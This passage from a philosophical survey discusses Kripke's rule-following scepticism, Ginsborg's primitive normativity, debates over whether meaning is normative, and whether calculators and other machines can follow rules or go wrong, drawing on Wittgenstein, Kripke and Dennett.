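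Ginsborg could answer that 15 was not appropriate after 14, given the numbers before it, and that we can notice this without a rule, much as we notice a wrong note in an unfamiliar tune. We could then set aside the steps that didn't fit when the child took them. This works well for one stray number in a long series, but badly for a child who got most of her early numbers wrong, because she had no regular series for the wrong ones to stand out from.

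### Finitude and guidance

In his earlier paper, Miller raised Kripke's objection from finitude against Ginsborg. Her second condition doesn't help her answer it, because a speaker who isn't disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers isn't disposed to take that sum to be appropriate either.

Ginsborg could say that the sum of the two enormous numbers is the appropriate answer, given the sums the speaker has already done, whether or not anyone could ever give it. But she can't use this to fix what the speaker means without changing her verdict on the person who unknowingly means quaddition. On Ginsborg's account, that person means quaddition because of what they are disposed to say and to find appropriate, even though "125" is the appropriate answer given their past uses.

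Miller also objects to Ginsborg's denial that a speaker's understanding of a word guides her use of it. Ginsborg gives her reasons for the denial in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity* (2012), using Wittgenstein's story of a builder who calls "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him one. In her version, the builder also sometimes points to a covered stone, and the assistant lifts the tarpaulin and says which kind it is. A man under hypnosis could do all this without understanding the word. Kripke would say that the hypnotised man has nothing to guide him in what he says. But any such guide would itself have to mean something, and the regress would begin again. Ginsborg thinks it is enough for understanding if the assistant takes the builder's shout to call for bringing a slab, and the sight of a slab to call for saying the word. He then grasps how to use "slab" without grasping anything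 that guides his use.

Miller's objection has some force. An adult who writes 1002 after 1000 can explain this by saying that she was adding two. But the counting girl's sense that "42" fits doesn't explain why she said it, since her natural tendencies would have led her to say it anyway. Her understanding can therefore seem to have no effect on her behaviour. Ginsborg holds that the girl's sense of what fits does affect what she does, and presumably it explains why she argues with the adult who suggests "43". Ginsborg also accepts that adults justify their answers by rules they have in mind. She denies only that every such rule could rest on another, and on this she agrees with Wright.

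### Is a sense of fit enough?

Ginsborg can explain why Wittgenstein's man with the dividers isn't following a rule. His movements are random, so he has no stable disposition to accompany his conviction.

A man who always hums the same march when he climbs stairs is a harder case. He never hums it anywhere else, and each time he feels that humming it is appropriate. He has both the disposition and the attitude. Yet the march doesn't mean stairs, and if he hums it one day on a steep path, he hasn't said anything false about the path. This suggests that taking a response to be appropriate can't by itself determine when it is correct to apply a word to something. A speaker who means yellow by "yellow" has to be able to say something false with it, and neither her habits nor her sense that a response is appropriate seems to explain how she can.

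Ginsborg holds that a noise can become a candidate for truth or falsity only if its users take some uses of it to be appropriate. The man on the stairs raises the question of whether this attitude is also sufficient. Her best reply is probably that the builder's assistant says "slab" when he uncovers a slab and also fetches a slab when somebody else says the word, whereas the man on the stairs doesn't do anything when somebody else hums the march. This difference is important, but if it is what gives "slab" a meaning, then the meaning depends on the word's use between people as well as on the sense of fit.

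The attitude also seems to be a thought, roughly "this is appropriate", and Kripke's sceptic asks what gives any thought its content. Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, questions Ginsborg's claim that her account avoids the sceptic's regress. One way to start the regress is to ask whether the girl takes "42" to be appropriate or *quappropriate*, where "43" is quappropriate after "40". Ginsborg answers that the girl never gave herself a rule to go on appropriately, so it doesn't matter what she previously meant by "appropriate". Ginsborg adds that we don't seem to learn what it is for something to be appropriate in the way we learn "green", by going on from examples of the word's use.

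The answer stops the sceptic from appealing to the girl's past meaning, but it doesn't explain why her present attitude counts as finding "42" appropriate and not just familiar. Ginsborg concedes that she takes this attitude for granted and has no general account of how thoughts get their content.

This is why Miller thinks Ginsborg's middle way may turn out to be one of the positions on either side of it. If the girl's attitude has a content, Ginsborg accepts unexplained content, as McDowell does. If it is only a feeling that accompanies the girl's response, the view is a version of dispositionalism. *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge* also concludes that primitive normativity offers no way out of Kripke's dilemma, because two of Ginsborg's central claims make her account fail a test that follows from the dilemma.

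Miller seems too harsh in seeing no reason to prefer Ginsborg's view to McDowell's. McDowell leaves unexplained what it is to mean yellow, what it is to mean plus, and so on for every word, whereas Ginsborg leaves one attitude unexplained and tries to account for the rest by what people are disposed to do. She also addresses how a child who doesn't understand a rule could come to understand it, which was the least developed part of McDowell's account.

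### A local conception of the rule

Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, notices that Ginsborg says the counting girl may lack any conception of what "42" after "40" has in common with "40" after "38". But Ginsborg also imagines the girl insisting that "42" fits what she was doing before, which sounds like a conception of some kind.

Thornton thinks Ginsborg has to hold that the girl has no conception of what she is trying to do, because if "42" had to accord with something she had in mind, the sceptic could ask what that was. But Thornton argues that a child with no such conception can't fail at what she is doing. She would only have conformed to a pattern, and an observer could find any number of patterns that her numbers conform to.

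He proposes instead that the girl has a local conception of the rule. She can't state it in general terms, but she can show what she means with examples, and say "this one comes next" or "that one goes with these". Her conception is also local in its range, and may not cover numbers above 100. Similarly, a child who sorts bright toys may not know what to do with a very dark green or clear green glass.

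Ginsborg had considered a similar view, on which the girl takes herself to be doing the same as before. She objected that the girl would also need to grasp a rule telling her to do the same as before, and the sceptic could then ask what she meant by "same". Thornton replies that Ginsborg's own notion has this problem too, because a rule might require the next move to stand out from the earlier ones, not to fit in with them. He seems to confuse fitting with resembling, since in a game where each move has to contrast with the last, a contrasting move fits.

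Thornton's proposal does help with a later stage of learning. Fodor argued that nobody can learn the concept green, because a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to green things, and she couldn't consider that hypothesis unless she already had the concept. On Thornton's view, the child can compare how other people use "green" with how she sorts toys, and then widen or adjust what she already grasps. The concept she starts with is narrower than the one she learns, so she isn't learning something she already has.

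Thornton acknowledges that the sceptic can challenge a local conception as easily as a general rule, so the account has to rely on a more direct answer to Kripke, such as McDowell's. And because a local conception is still a conception, it doesn't explain how a child first gets one. Thornton has to say either that the one-year-old who has learned the clapping game has a conception of it, or that nothing she does in it can yet be right or wrong. Neither seems quite true of a baby who claps, waits for her father to clap back, and looks puzzled when he waves instead.

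## Does meaning involve norms at all?

A trained reaction seemed to lack something because nothing in it made a response right or wrong. Many philosophers go further and say that meaning determines what a speaker *ought* to say, and that no description of habits, feelings and causes could establish this. Most of Kripke's readers at first took this claim, known as the normativity thesis, to be obvious. Its critics accept that words have correct and incorrect uses, but deny that a word's meaning obliges anyone to use it correctly.

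### From "correct" to "ought"

The best-known argument for the thesis has only one premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls it the simple argument. For "yellow" it goes like this:

1. If a speaker means yellow by "yellow", it is correct for her to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is yellow.
2. So if she means yellow by "yellow", she ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is yellow.

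Boghossian argued this way in 1989. Hardly anyone disputes the first line, provided that applying a word means asserting something with it. Someone who asks "Is that tulip yellow?" about a white tulip has used the word "yellow" without applying it.

The second line can't be right as it stands. "If and only if" works in both directions, so the speaker would have to call every yellow thing yellow. Nobody could do this, and most philosophers accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Whether a description is correct doesn't depend on what the speaker is able to do. It would be correct to call any one of these things yellow, but she does nothing wrong by keeping quiet.

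In 2007 the philosopher Daniel Whiting, who defends the thesis, proposed dropping one of the two directions, so that a speaker ought to apply "yellow" to a thing *only if* it is yellow. She then no longer has to apply the word to every yellow thing. But Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi pointed out that the new version requires almost nothing. If a flower is white, it follows only that she has no duty to call it yellow. She may still be allowed to, just as people may whistle in the street without having a duty to.

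Whiting's later version replaces "ought" with "may". A speaker may apply "yellow" to a thing if and only if it is yellow, which amounts to saying that she ought not to apply it to anything else. This seems the best of the formulas, because she can always comply by saying nothing, and the rule still forbids her to call the white flower under the lamp yellow.

Some philosophers keep the "ought" but widen what it covers. On their version, she ought either to apply "yellow" to all and only yellow things or to stop meaning yellow by it. But since nobody can label every yellow thing, she could comply only by changing what she means. The wide "ought" therefore has to cover a prohibition like Whiting's instead of the full "if and only if". Even then, it treats two ways of complying as equally good. Before she speaks, the woman under the lamp could carry the flower to the window, or she could decide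 to mean something else by "yellow".

In *Normativity of meaning in local contexts*, Wultański (2026) describes a dilemma for the thesis that meaning is normative: correctness conditions are too weak to amount to a norm, and rules that prescribe how to use a word impose obligations that people can't meet. Whiting's appeal to permission avoids the second problem but leaves open whether correctness implies even a prohibition.

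### Lies and small talk

When a thief asked a woman which flowerpot hid the key, she said "the white one", although the flower in that pot was yellow. Whiting's rule forbids calling a yellow flower "white", yet she didn't misuse the word. Whiting answers that the prohibition is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, as a road accident can outweigh a promise to be at lunch.

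Kaplan (2023), in *The structure of semantic norms*, quotes an example from Gideon Rosen in which a speaker seems to have no reason to avoid a wrong answer, not even an outweighed one. An adult is playing number games with a child who is getting frustrated. She asks him what 68 + 57 is, and he hesitates and says 126 to cheer her up. Rosen thinks that, given the man's aim, the fact that the answer was wrong gave him no reason against giving it.

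The example also works without kindness. According to Hattiangadi, a real duty still holds when nobody feels like doing it. Suppose a neighbour asks the woman what colour her new curtains are. They are a complicated white, but she says "yellow" because it's quicker, and neither of them cares. Whiting would say she has still violated a semantic obligation, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen disagrees, because a speaker like this one chooses her word for what it means, so there is nothing semantic to criticise her for.

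If she did do something slightly wrong, she would have done the same wrong by saying "jaune" to a French neighbour, or by pointing to yellow on a colour chart. Her fault was carelessness with the truth, which doesn't depend on the meaning of the English word "yellow". This supports another of the critics' arguments, that any norm here belongs to the act of asserting. "Yellow" means the same in "Is it yellow?", "If it's yellow, I'll buy it" and "It's yellow", but only the last makes a speaker answerable for the colour of the curtains. Some philosophers hold, for example, that one must assert only what one knows. When she should keep quiet depends on both that rule and the meaning of "yellow", but her obligation to do so comes from the rule.

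Kaplan thinks both sides have been looking for the wrong kind of norm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished laws that impose duties from laws that confer authority. A law that empowers a governor to pardon criminals doesn't tell her whom to pardon. If she pardons everybody, she may neglect some other duty, but she hasn't broken that law. Kaplan suggests that the norms of meaning may be like this, in which case a liar doesn't break them either, but he doesn't argue that such norms exist. The governor can also use her authority and still pardon the wrong man, so a norm of this kind can't by itself explain what the original thesis was meant to explain, such as why it was wrong to call the white flower yellow.

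### Is correctness only a way of sorting?

Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, the thesis's most persistent critics, think that the simple argument exploits an ambiguity in the word "correct". They say that in the argument's first line, the word only sorts remarks into two groups, such as the true and the false, and that this sorting implies nothing about what anyone should do with them.

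Hattiangadi illustrates this with a theme park where it is correct for a child to play if and only if the child is at least a metre tall. Souza Filho (2025), in *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning*, notes that this rule may state either who is allowed to play or who is safe. On the second reading, it sorts children by height and forbids nothing. To get from "Peter isn't safe in there" to "Peter ought to stay out", one needs a further rule about keeping children away from danger.

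Whiting replies that if the rule is in force, people will be right to criticise a short child who plays, so the rule must be about what is allowed. Miller answers with a more arbitrary rule, under which a park admits only children who have eaten cornflakes for breakfast on some Tuesday in the past year. The managers may accept this rule and turn children away, and in that sense it is in force. But if Peter, who always has toast, climbs on a swing, he does nothing he ought not to do. If "in force" means instead that people really ought to obey the rule, Whiting has assumed what he wanted to prove.

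The example is slightly strained, since few people would write "correct" on a sign when they meant "safe". In *What Could and What Should Be Said?*, Honkasalo reports a better one from Rosen, who has some sympathy with the other side. A pianist may know that the correct note in the second bar of a sonata is a B and have no reason to play it, perhaps because she wants to make the audience laugh or prefers to play something else. If she plays another note, it is still wrong. So correctness can be definite without giving anyone a reason to aim at it.

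Whiting also takes from Rosen the idea that the flower's being yellow *makes* the remark correct, while calling it correct says something more, namely that it has the feature such remarks need. This extra element may be normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the critic's notion of correctness and Whiting's still sort remarks in exactly the same way, so Whiting has to show that a theory of meaning needs Whiting's richer notion.

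The critics can also explain why people find an "ought" in meaning so easily. Someone who wants to stay dry ought to carry an umbrella in the rain, but a theory of rain doesn't have to account for this, as Hattiangadi says in a passage quoted in Liebesman's *The Normativity of Meaning*. Similarly, someone who wants to tell the truth about a white flower ought not to call it yellow. Verheggen sees a difference, because the weather matters to people only if they have certain desires, whereas what their words mean bears on every remark they intend to make, even if what it requires of them depends on what they want to do. This is true, and even a liar has to attend to what her words mean. But gravity also bears on every step a person takes, wherever she wants to go, and that doesn't make gravity normative.

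### Boghossian's second thoughts

In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) gives up the conclusion of his own earlier argument and says that the thesis that meaning is normative has "no plausibility whatever" for the meanings of words. A person who knowingly says something false is still making an assertion, so the meaning of her words determines only what she should say *if* she wants to tell the truth.

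Boghossian thinks belief is different. People ought to believe that a flower is yellow only if it is yellow, regardless of what they want. It doesn't follow that they ought to believe every truth, which would be as impossible as labelling every daffodil. He holds that this norm is part of what makes a state of mind a belief, and that it explains why people ought to follow their evidence.

This fits the case of the woman under the lamp better than the simple argument did. Her evidence supported the belief that the flower was yellow, so in one sense she believed what she ought to. In another sense, which Boghossian calls objective, she ought not to have believed it, because the flower was white. When she told the thief that the flower over the key was white, she didn't believe what she said, so she didn't violate this norm by saying it.

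Allan Gibbard, whose work Boghossian is discussing, worried that such a norm would make every fact normative. If "Mallory reached the summit of Everest" were equivalent to "One ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit", a fact about a mountaineer would be a fact about what people ought to believe. Boghossian answers that a person can understand reaching a summit without having the idea of "ought", but can't understand *believing* that Mallory reached it without seeing that one ought to believe it only if he did.

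Boghossian is less sure whether the norm comes from belief or from its content (what is believed). Wanting a flower to be yellow, or idly entertaining the thought that it is, doesn't seem to come with an "ought". He suggests that we can understand wanting only through believing, since people want things to be different from how they believe them to be. If the same were true of every attitude, content itself would be normative. He leaves the question open, mainly because of idle thoughts. Glüer and Wikforss reject the whole approach in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). They call the link between content and correctness "normatively innocent" and argue that appealing to belief doesn't add a norm to it.

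### Misusing a word

So far, correctness has meant truth. Other defenders of the thesis say this is a mistake, because a speaker can say something false without misusing a word. *Normativity and correctness* makes this objection to Hattiangadi, and the philosopher Alan Millar builds an account on the distinction between falsehood and misuse. Roughly, it is correct in his sense to apply "yellow" to a thing if and only if one intends to express the belief that it is yellow. The woman under the lamp therefore used the word correctly. If she had thought the flower was white and said "yellow" by a slip of the tongue, she would have misused the word, even if the flower was yellow.

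Honkasalo, who rejects the normativity thesis, thinks this consideration also counts against Whiting. Whiting's rule forbids the woman to say "yellow" under the lamp, although no other word would express what she wants to say. A rule that doesn't depend on what speakers are trying to communicate is unlikely to be a rule of meaning. Honkasalo adds that Millar's notion doesn't need an "ought" either, because we can say which words the woman *can* use to express her belief without saying which ones she should use.

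The critics also reply to Millar with the case of a man who regularly says "arcane" when he is talking about old buildings. If he does this consistently enough, they argue, then by "arcane" he means ancient, and he isn't misusing his own word. He has a reason to change only if he wants his neighbours to understand him. Millar answers that a person who uses a word takes part in a practice with rules, and so becomes committed to adjusting his use when he finds that it breaks the rules. He can also withdraw from the practice, so he has no unconditional duty to use the word in any particular way. This describes the visitor with the phrasebook quite well, since once he discovers the misprint he will start saying "white" for white flowers or go back to his own language.

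Millar's rules give words their meanings, whereas in the simple argument the norms follow from meanings that words already have. Critics often say that nobody can break a rule that gives a word its meaning, since whoever departs from it just means something else. Ice hockey suggests that people can break a rule that helps define what they are doing. The rule against spearing, which means jabbing an opponent with the stick, is part of what makes the game ice hockey, but players sometimes break it on purpose and are still playing ice hockey. Hockey players could state this rule, however, whereas few speakers could state a rule for "yellow". The American philosopher W. V. Quine warned that a linguistic rule that nobody has explicitly adopted might be only "an idle label" for what people do anyway. Sellars and Brandom ran into the same problem when they looked for rules in the behaviour of people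 who couldn't yet state any.

Another suggestion is that meaning makes speakers' remarks open to assessment by others, rather than guiding the speakers themselves. *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020) objects that supporters of this view can't explain what makes an assessment appropriate, and concludes that prescriptions come from people's attitudes, not from meaning itself.

### The speaker's own "ought"

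Ginsborg agrees with the critics that the meaning of "yellow" gives nobody even a weak reason to say the word or to avoid it. But in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, she argues that they have considered only two readings of "ought", one on which it gives the speaker a reason and one on which it is just another way of talking about truth. She proposes a third, on which "ought" expresses a speaker's sense that her use of a word is appropriate in the primitive way. Ginsborg thinks a speaker must take this attitude to her own uses to understand the word at all.

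Ginsborg doesn't think truth could replace this attitude, since she holds that a noise can't be true or false without it. A defender of dispositions might answer that the builder's assistant already knows what "slab" means, simply by being disposed to say it of slabs. On this view, he sees that the stone is a slab and concludes that what he said was true, and thinking it correct is just drawing that conclusion. Ginsborg replies that this leaves him with nothing to draw the conclusion from. If knowing what "slab" means is just having the disposition, then accepting that his remark is true is no more than making it.

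Ginsborg's reading also depends on who is speaking. Suppose an outsider says that, for the visitor, "yellow" ought to go with white things, because that's what he means by it. The outsider may mean that the visitor would be speaking truly if he called white things "yellow", or that he has some reason to do so, and a dispositional theory can accept either. But when an English speaker says that "yellow" ought to go with daffodils, she is expressing her own sense of what fits. Ginsborg thinks the critics treat every such remark as if it came from an outsider.

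Ginsborg accepts that, on this view, the formula "If a speaker means yellow by 'yellow', she ought to apply it to yellow things" is no longer true in general. It follows only that the speaker *takes it* that she ought to, so a critic may think that Ginsborg has conceded the point. A naturalist can explain why people believe in ghosts without admitting that there are any, and perhaps he can explain in the same way why speakers believe that they ought to say "yellow". Ginsborg's best answer is that nobody can take this view of her own words while she is using them. But this shows at most that speakers can't avoid the attitude. It is still possible that nothing makes the attitude right, as it was for the child who was sure of "43".

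### What happens to McDowell's argument?

McDowell writes that learning a word's meaning means acquiring an understanding that "obliges us" to judge and speak in certain ways. If the critics are right, he has to give up this claim or limit it to people who want to tell the truth.

His argument against a norm-free basic level is stronger. The critics accept its first step, that a sound means something only if some uses of it would be correct and others incorrect. The next two steps hold against Wright's 1980 view even if correctness is only truth. If the community's settled verdicts have no standard to meet, they are neither true nor false, and the six people at the table who all say "yellow" have not called anything yellow.

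The critics' objection defeats a shorter argument that people often draw from McDowell's, namely that meaning can't consist in behaviour, feelings or causes because meaning involves oughts and they contain none. The critics deny that meaning involves oughts. A basic level without oughts could still include correctness, because it might contain whatever makes some remarks true and others false. Fodor and Millikan both describe such a level. Their accounts may fail for other reasons, but McDowell can't reject them just because they leave out obligations.

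The sixth step says that communal correction gives people only the illusion of norms. We can now read this as an illusion about truth or about obligation. If it were about truth, nobody could have it, because a false belief needs a content that can be false. An illusion about obligation is possible, since people might mean what they say and be wrong only in thinking that their words oblige them to say it. McDowell's conclusion therefore follows only if the illusion is about truth.

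Kripke's case against dispositions changes in a similar way. In Liebesman's reconstruction of one of Kripke's arguments, if dispositions settle what a speaker means, and what she means settles what she ought to say, then dispositions settle what she ought to say, which Kripke thinks they can't do. The critics deny that meaning settles what a speaker ought to say, and Souza Filho concludes that the normativity of meaning doesn't threaten a naturalistic theory.

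However, the woman's summer of flowers is still puzzling. Even if she had no duty to avoid mistakes, a theory of meaning has to settle whether she meant yellow and made 3 mistakes, or meant "yellow, or white under that lamp" and made none. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, Kripke's objection that people are disposed to make errors requires only that a theory leave room for error, and doesn't refer to obligations.

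One proposal for drawing the line is Davidson's principle of charity, on which the best interpretation of a speaker makes what she says and believes as true and as coherent as possible overall. The second meaning makes even her remarks under the lamp true, but it makes her wrong when she carries a flower to the window and says that she was mistaken. If she does this often enough, yellow is the more charitable interpretation. Some philosophers count charity as a norm because it appeals to rationality, while Glüer and Wikforss reply that it determines what a speaker means without requiring her to do anything. Either way, Kripke's sceptic can ask why this principle is right, rather than one that counts coherence only until next June.

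## Does a calculating machine follow rules?

A pocket calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 has gone wrong, though nobody thinks it had a duty to show 125. Calculators are therefore good candidates for correctness without obligation. They also react without thinking, since their circuits connect the keys to the display with no interpretation in between. If something makes 5 the wrong answer for a calculator, perhaps something similar makes "yellow" the wrong word for a white flower.

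### Reading without understanding

Wittgenstein approaches machines by first discussing how people read. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he uses "reading" to mean saying aloud what is on a page, writing from dictation or playing from a score, and deliberately leaves out understanding what one reads. A practised reader can do this while thinking about something else, and be unable to say afterwards what he has read. Wittgenstein says such a man functions as "a mere reading-machine".

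The trainer who turned people into reading-machines couldn't say which word was the first a pupil really read, though for a device he could point to the moment when someone connected the wires. In §158 an objector replies that if we knew more about the brain, we could see the training set up a connection there and say, "Now he has read this word." Wittgenstein asks how the objector knows that there is such a connection. If he knows this without looking, all he has is a form of explanation that he finds very convincing.

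This doubt now looks dated, because few people question that learning to read changes the brain. But even if a scientist found the connection, she would first have had to decide which pupils could read in order to discover what their brains had in common. If she then met a boy who lacked the connection but read every newspaper aloud without a mistake, she would revise her theory rather than deny that he could read.

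Knowing how a machine works also doesn't settle which of its results are right. In §§162 and 163, a pupil copies print into handwriting using a table that lists printed letters beside handwritten ones. If he always writes *b* for A, *c* for B and so on, with *a* for Z, Wittgenstein thinks we would still say that he derived his letters from the table, though by a different scheme from ours. If he writes *n* for the first A, *o* for the next and *p* for the one after that, he may still be deriving them, and Wittgenstein asks where the line runs between this and writing at random. Similarly, an engineer who finds a machine that prints *b* for A can't tell from its mechanism alone whether it is a broken copier or a working cipher machine.

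### Parts that bend and melt

The picture of meaning as a super-rigid machine starts from a drawing of a machine, which people read without considering that the parts might bend or melt. In §193 Wittgenstein also points out that people usually do consider this when they predict what an actual machine will do. An engineer predicting whether a pump will still be working in March, for example, thinks about worn valves and broken rods.

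"This machine adds" can mean two things. The speaker may be predicting which figures will appear when people press certain keys, and if a part breaks, the prediction was false. Or the speaker may be treating the machine as a symbol for addition, in which case a broken part makes the machine faulty but doesn't make the statement false.

Wittgenstein had seen the difficulty in the early 1930s. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, quotes a passage from the *Philosophical Grammar*, a book compiled from Wittgenstein's typescripts of those years. In it, someone suggests that the sense of a sign is its effect, like the effect of the holes in a pianola roll on the keys and hammers. But a pianola in bad condition produces hisses and bangs from the same holes. The person might answer that the sense is the effect on a mechanism in *good* condition, and that the sense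 of an order is its effect on an obedient man. Wittgenstein then asks what the criterion of obedience is.

### A calculator that nobody made

In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that has come into existence by accident. Somebody presses its keys without meaning to, or an animal walks over it, and it produces the product of 25 and 20. He responds that it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics. A caretaker uses "500" in this way when he orders chairs to fill a hall with 20 rows of 25.

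Suppose the machine lies in a wood where only badgers tread on it. It is hard to see why 500 would be the right answer there, or 499 a wrong one, since nobody has asked a question. If the caretaker takes the machine home and uses it to work out how many chairs to order, 499 will leave someone without a seat, and he can fairly say that the machine got the sum wrong. The machine still has no designer, so use alone seems able to give a machine a standard of correctness.

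Making a calculating machine out of flesh wouldn't make it follow rules either. Wittgenstein also imagines a human calculating machine, trained to read through the proofs of a mathematical system, nod after every correctly drawn conclusion, and shake its head and stop at a mistake. He says we could imagine this creature as "otherwise perfectly imbecile". A mathematician could rely on its nods to sort the proofs perfectly, as the caretaker relies on his machine, but the creature itself never uses numbers for anything.

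### Kripke's adding machine

In his 1982 book, Kripke discusses machines while looking for a fact that would rule out quus. Someone might say that a speaker means addition because she works like an adding machine, or because she means by "plus" whatever function a certain machine computes. Kripke responds by asking what "machine" means here.

"Machine" may mean a program. But a program written on paper is a text, and somebody who understands "count" as "quount" can read its instructions so that they give 5 for 68 + 57. The speaker might reply that a machine doesn't read its program, since an engineer loads it and electric currents then carry out the calculation. She would be right, but she would then be relying on the physical machine and no longer on the text.

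A physical machine is finite. A calculator with room for eight digits can't take in a nine-digit number, so everything it will ever do fits both addition and any function that differs from addition only for longer numbers. A machine can also break down. If a wire melts or a gear slips, a machine that added correctly yesterday may give a wrong answer today. The speaker presumably wants "plus" to stand for what the machine does when it works properly, not for whatever it does when a gear slips, so she has to say what working properly is. Kripke argues that what counts as working properly depends on the program as the designer intended it, and that nobody can discover this from the machine alone.

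Suppose an engineer opens a machine that shows 5 for 68 + 57. She finds a thin metal strip that bends whenever someone enters a number of 57 or more. While the strip is bent, the display shows 5. If the maker built the machine to add, the strip is defective. If he built it to compute quus, the strip works as intended, and a stiffer one that let 125 appear would be defective. The same mechanism, behaving in the same way, can therefore be a broken adder or a working quadder, depending on what it was built to compute.

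Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* why calling the 5 an obvious malfunction doesn't answer the sceptic. The 5 is a malfunction only if the machine is running a program for addition, and the sceptic was asking which program it is running.

In daily life this causes no trouble, because we can read the label or ask the manufacturer. But the sceptic was asking what makes it true that a person means addition. If we answer that the machine adds because its designer meant it to, the same question arises about the designer.

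A defender of the machine can argue that the strip shows whether it computes plus or quus. An ordinary adder treats each column of figures alike, while a machine for quus, as Kripke first defined it, needs an extra part that responds to 57. An engineer can therefore tell the two apart before anyone has entered a large number. This reply is better than Kripke allows for, since he says little about what one might learn by taking a machine to pieces. But it shows only what the machine will do with numbers it can take in, not what it is supposed to do, because the engineer found the same strip whatever the maker intended.

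*Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual account of physical computation and argues that it can meet Kripke's criticisms without circularity. For instance, one might say that a machine computes the sum if it would give the sum as long as its parts stayed below a certain temperature and it never ran out of memory. A physicist could state these conditions without mentioning anyone's intentions. They may well explain what it is for a machine to compute a function, but it is less clear that they explain what it is for a machine to go wrong. A fuse melts when it is working properly, so melting isn't a fault in itself. Whoever lists the normal conditions has to decide which changes to exclude, and will usually decide by asking what the machine is for.

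A machine can also show the wrong answer even when every part works. Suppose a programmer who wants an addition program leaves in a line from an old lecture about quus, and the display shows 5. *On malfunctioning software* holds that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which one analyses it. Here the chip carried out every line, but the program didn't do what the programmer wanted.

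Kripke directed his argument at functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of the part it plays in producing other states and behaviour, much as with the internal states of a computer. Burgess begins his discussion of this criticism with the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of a function as an activity or purpose natural to a thing or intended for it. He thinks the definition exposes an ambiguity between activity and purpose that bears on Kripke's argument. The activity of a calculator with the bending strip is giving 5, whatever purpose its maker intended.

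*Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* extends the worry to the definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs physical computations. This seems to follow if Kripke is right, because no purely physical fact would then determine which computation a machine performs.

### Does the machine lack an interpretation?

Many people would say that a calculator only conforms to the rules of arithmetic and doesn't follow them. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) uses Wittgenstein's distinction to argue that a computer doesn't literally follow a rule, because it works by a purely causal procedure, and that describing it as following one doesn't affect how it functions.

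It is plausible that a calculator doesn't follow rules, but the paper's reason for thinking so is not. According to the paper, following a rule requires understanding it, which means giving it an interpretation. Wittgenstein argued that understanding can't always be an interpretation, since the interpretation would need another. If following a rule required interpreting it, the woman who says "yellow" without thinking wouldn't be following one either.

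A calculator's answers have causes, but so do the answers of a person naming colours, so having causes can't be the difference between them. The person has been brought up in a practice of using colour words, uses them for many purposes, and takes some of her own answers to be mistakes, and none of this is true of the calculator. When it shows a wrong answer, the person who notices the error is its owner, who also needed the sum.

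### The drinks machine in Panama

A drinks machine shows more clearly how much depends on the owner. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) describes one built in the US to accept quarters (25-cent coins). When a customer puts in a quarter, the machine enters an internal state, which Dennett calls Q, and accepts the coin. Sometimes a slug, a worthless metal disc, also puts it into Q. We say that the machine has made a mistake, and if enough people use slugs, the makers will fit a better coin tester.

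Panama has its own coin, the quarter-balboa. According to Dennett, American mints struck those dated 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard drinks machines can't distinguish the two coins. In the United States, a machine that accepts a quarter-balboa makes an error, because the coin is a kind of slug there. Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, without changing its coin tester. A quarter-balboa still puts the machine into the same state, but accepting the coin now counts as a success, and accepting a tourist's US quarter counts as an error.

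Dennett thinks a counter on the machine would not settle when the standard changed, even if it stood at well over a million after ten years of service in the United States and nobody reset it for the journey. If the Pepsi-Cola franchise holder in Panama chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived through a mix-up, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon notice that the machine is useful and start using it.

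Dennett brought up the drinks machine in a discussion with Fodor, who called it irrelevant on the grounds that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is philosophers' word for being about something. A book is about whales only because people wrote it and can read it, whereas a thought can be about whales without a reader. The American philosopher John Searle had defended this distinction between derived and underived intentionality, and Dennett counts Kripke and Dretske on the same side. In the terms used here, the drinks machine has a standard derived from the people who build, own and use it. *Machine Intentions* sets out a parallel view about action, on which a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises her.

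The example of a cashier shows the appeal of Fodor's view. The drinks company sends her from Ohio to Panama and tells her to take whatever coins the machines take. A customer hands her a quarter-balboa. She thinks "That's a US quarter" and drops it in the till. She has met the company's standard, but her thought was false, and it would have been false whatever the company wanted. When the drinks machine accepts the same coin and its owner is satisfied, there is no other standard that it has failed to meet.

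### Are people artefacts too?

Dennett replies that people are fancier versions of the drinks machine. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself put to sleep in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, the sleeper builds a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other sleepers' robots. He can't foresee four hundred years of trouble, so the robot must form its own plans, some of which may harm him. It can also report on its internal states. On Fodor's view, the robot still has only a derived standard, because everything about it goes back to its maker's wish to survive.

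Dennett then points out that the British biologist Richard Dawkins had described us in almost the same way. Dawkins called animals survival machines, shaped by natural selection to carry genes into the future. If the robot's plans have only a derived standard because it exists to protect a sleeper, then so do our thoughts, because we exist to protect our genes. We can ignore the interests of our genes, but the robot could also ignore the sleeper's.

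The argument seriously challenges the view that anything designed for a purpose can't have an original standard. But it doesn't show that our standards are derived in the way the drinks machine's was. The machine got its standard from people who had purposes and could tell a quarter from a slug, whereas genes have no purposes and can't tell things apart. Dennett sees the problem, and asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another even though nothing represents the reason. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he adds a comparison with the British mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that a perfect computing machine needn't know what arithmetic is.

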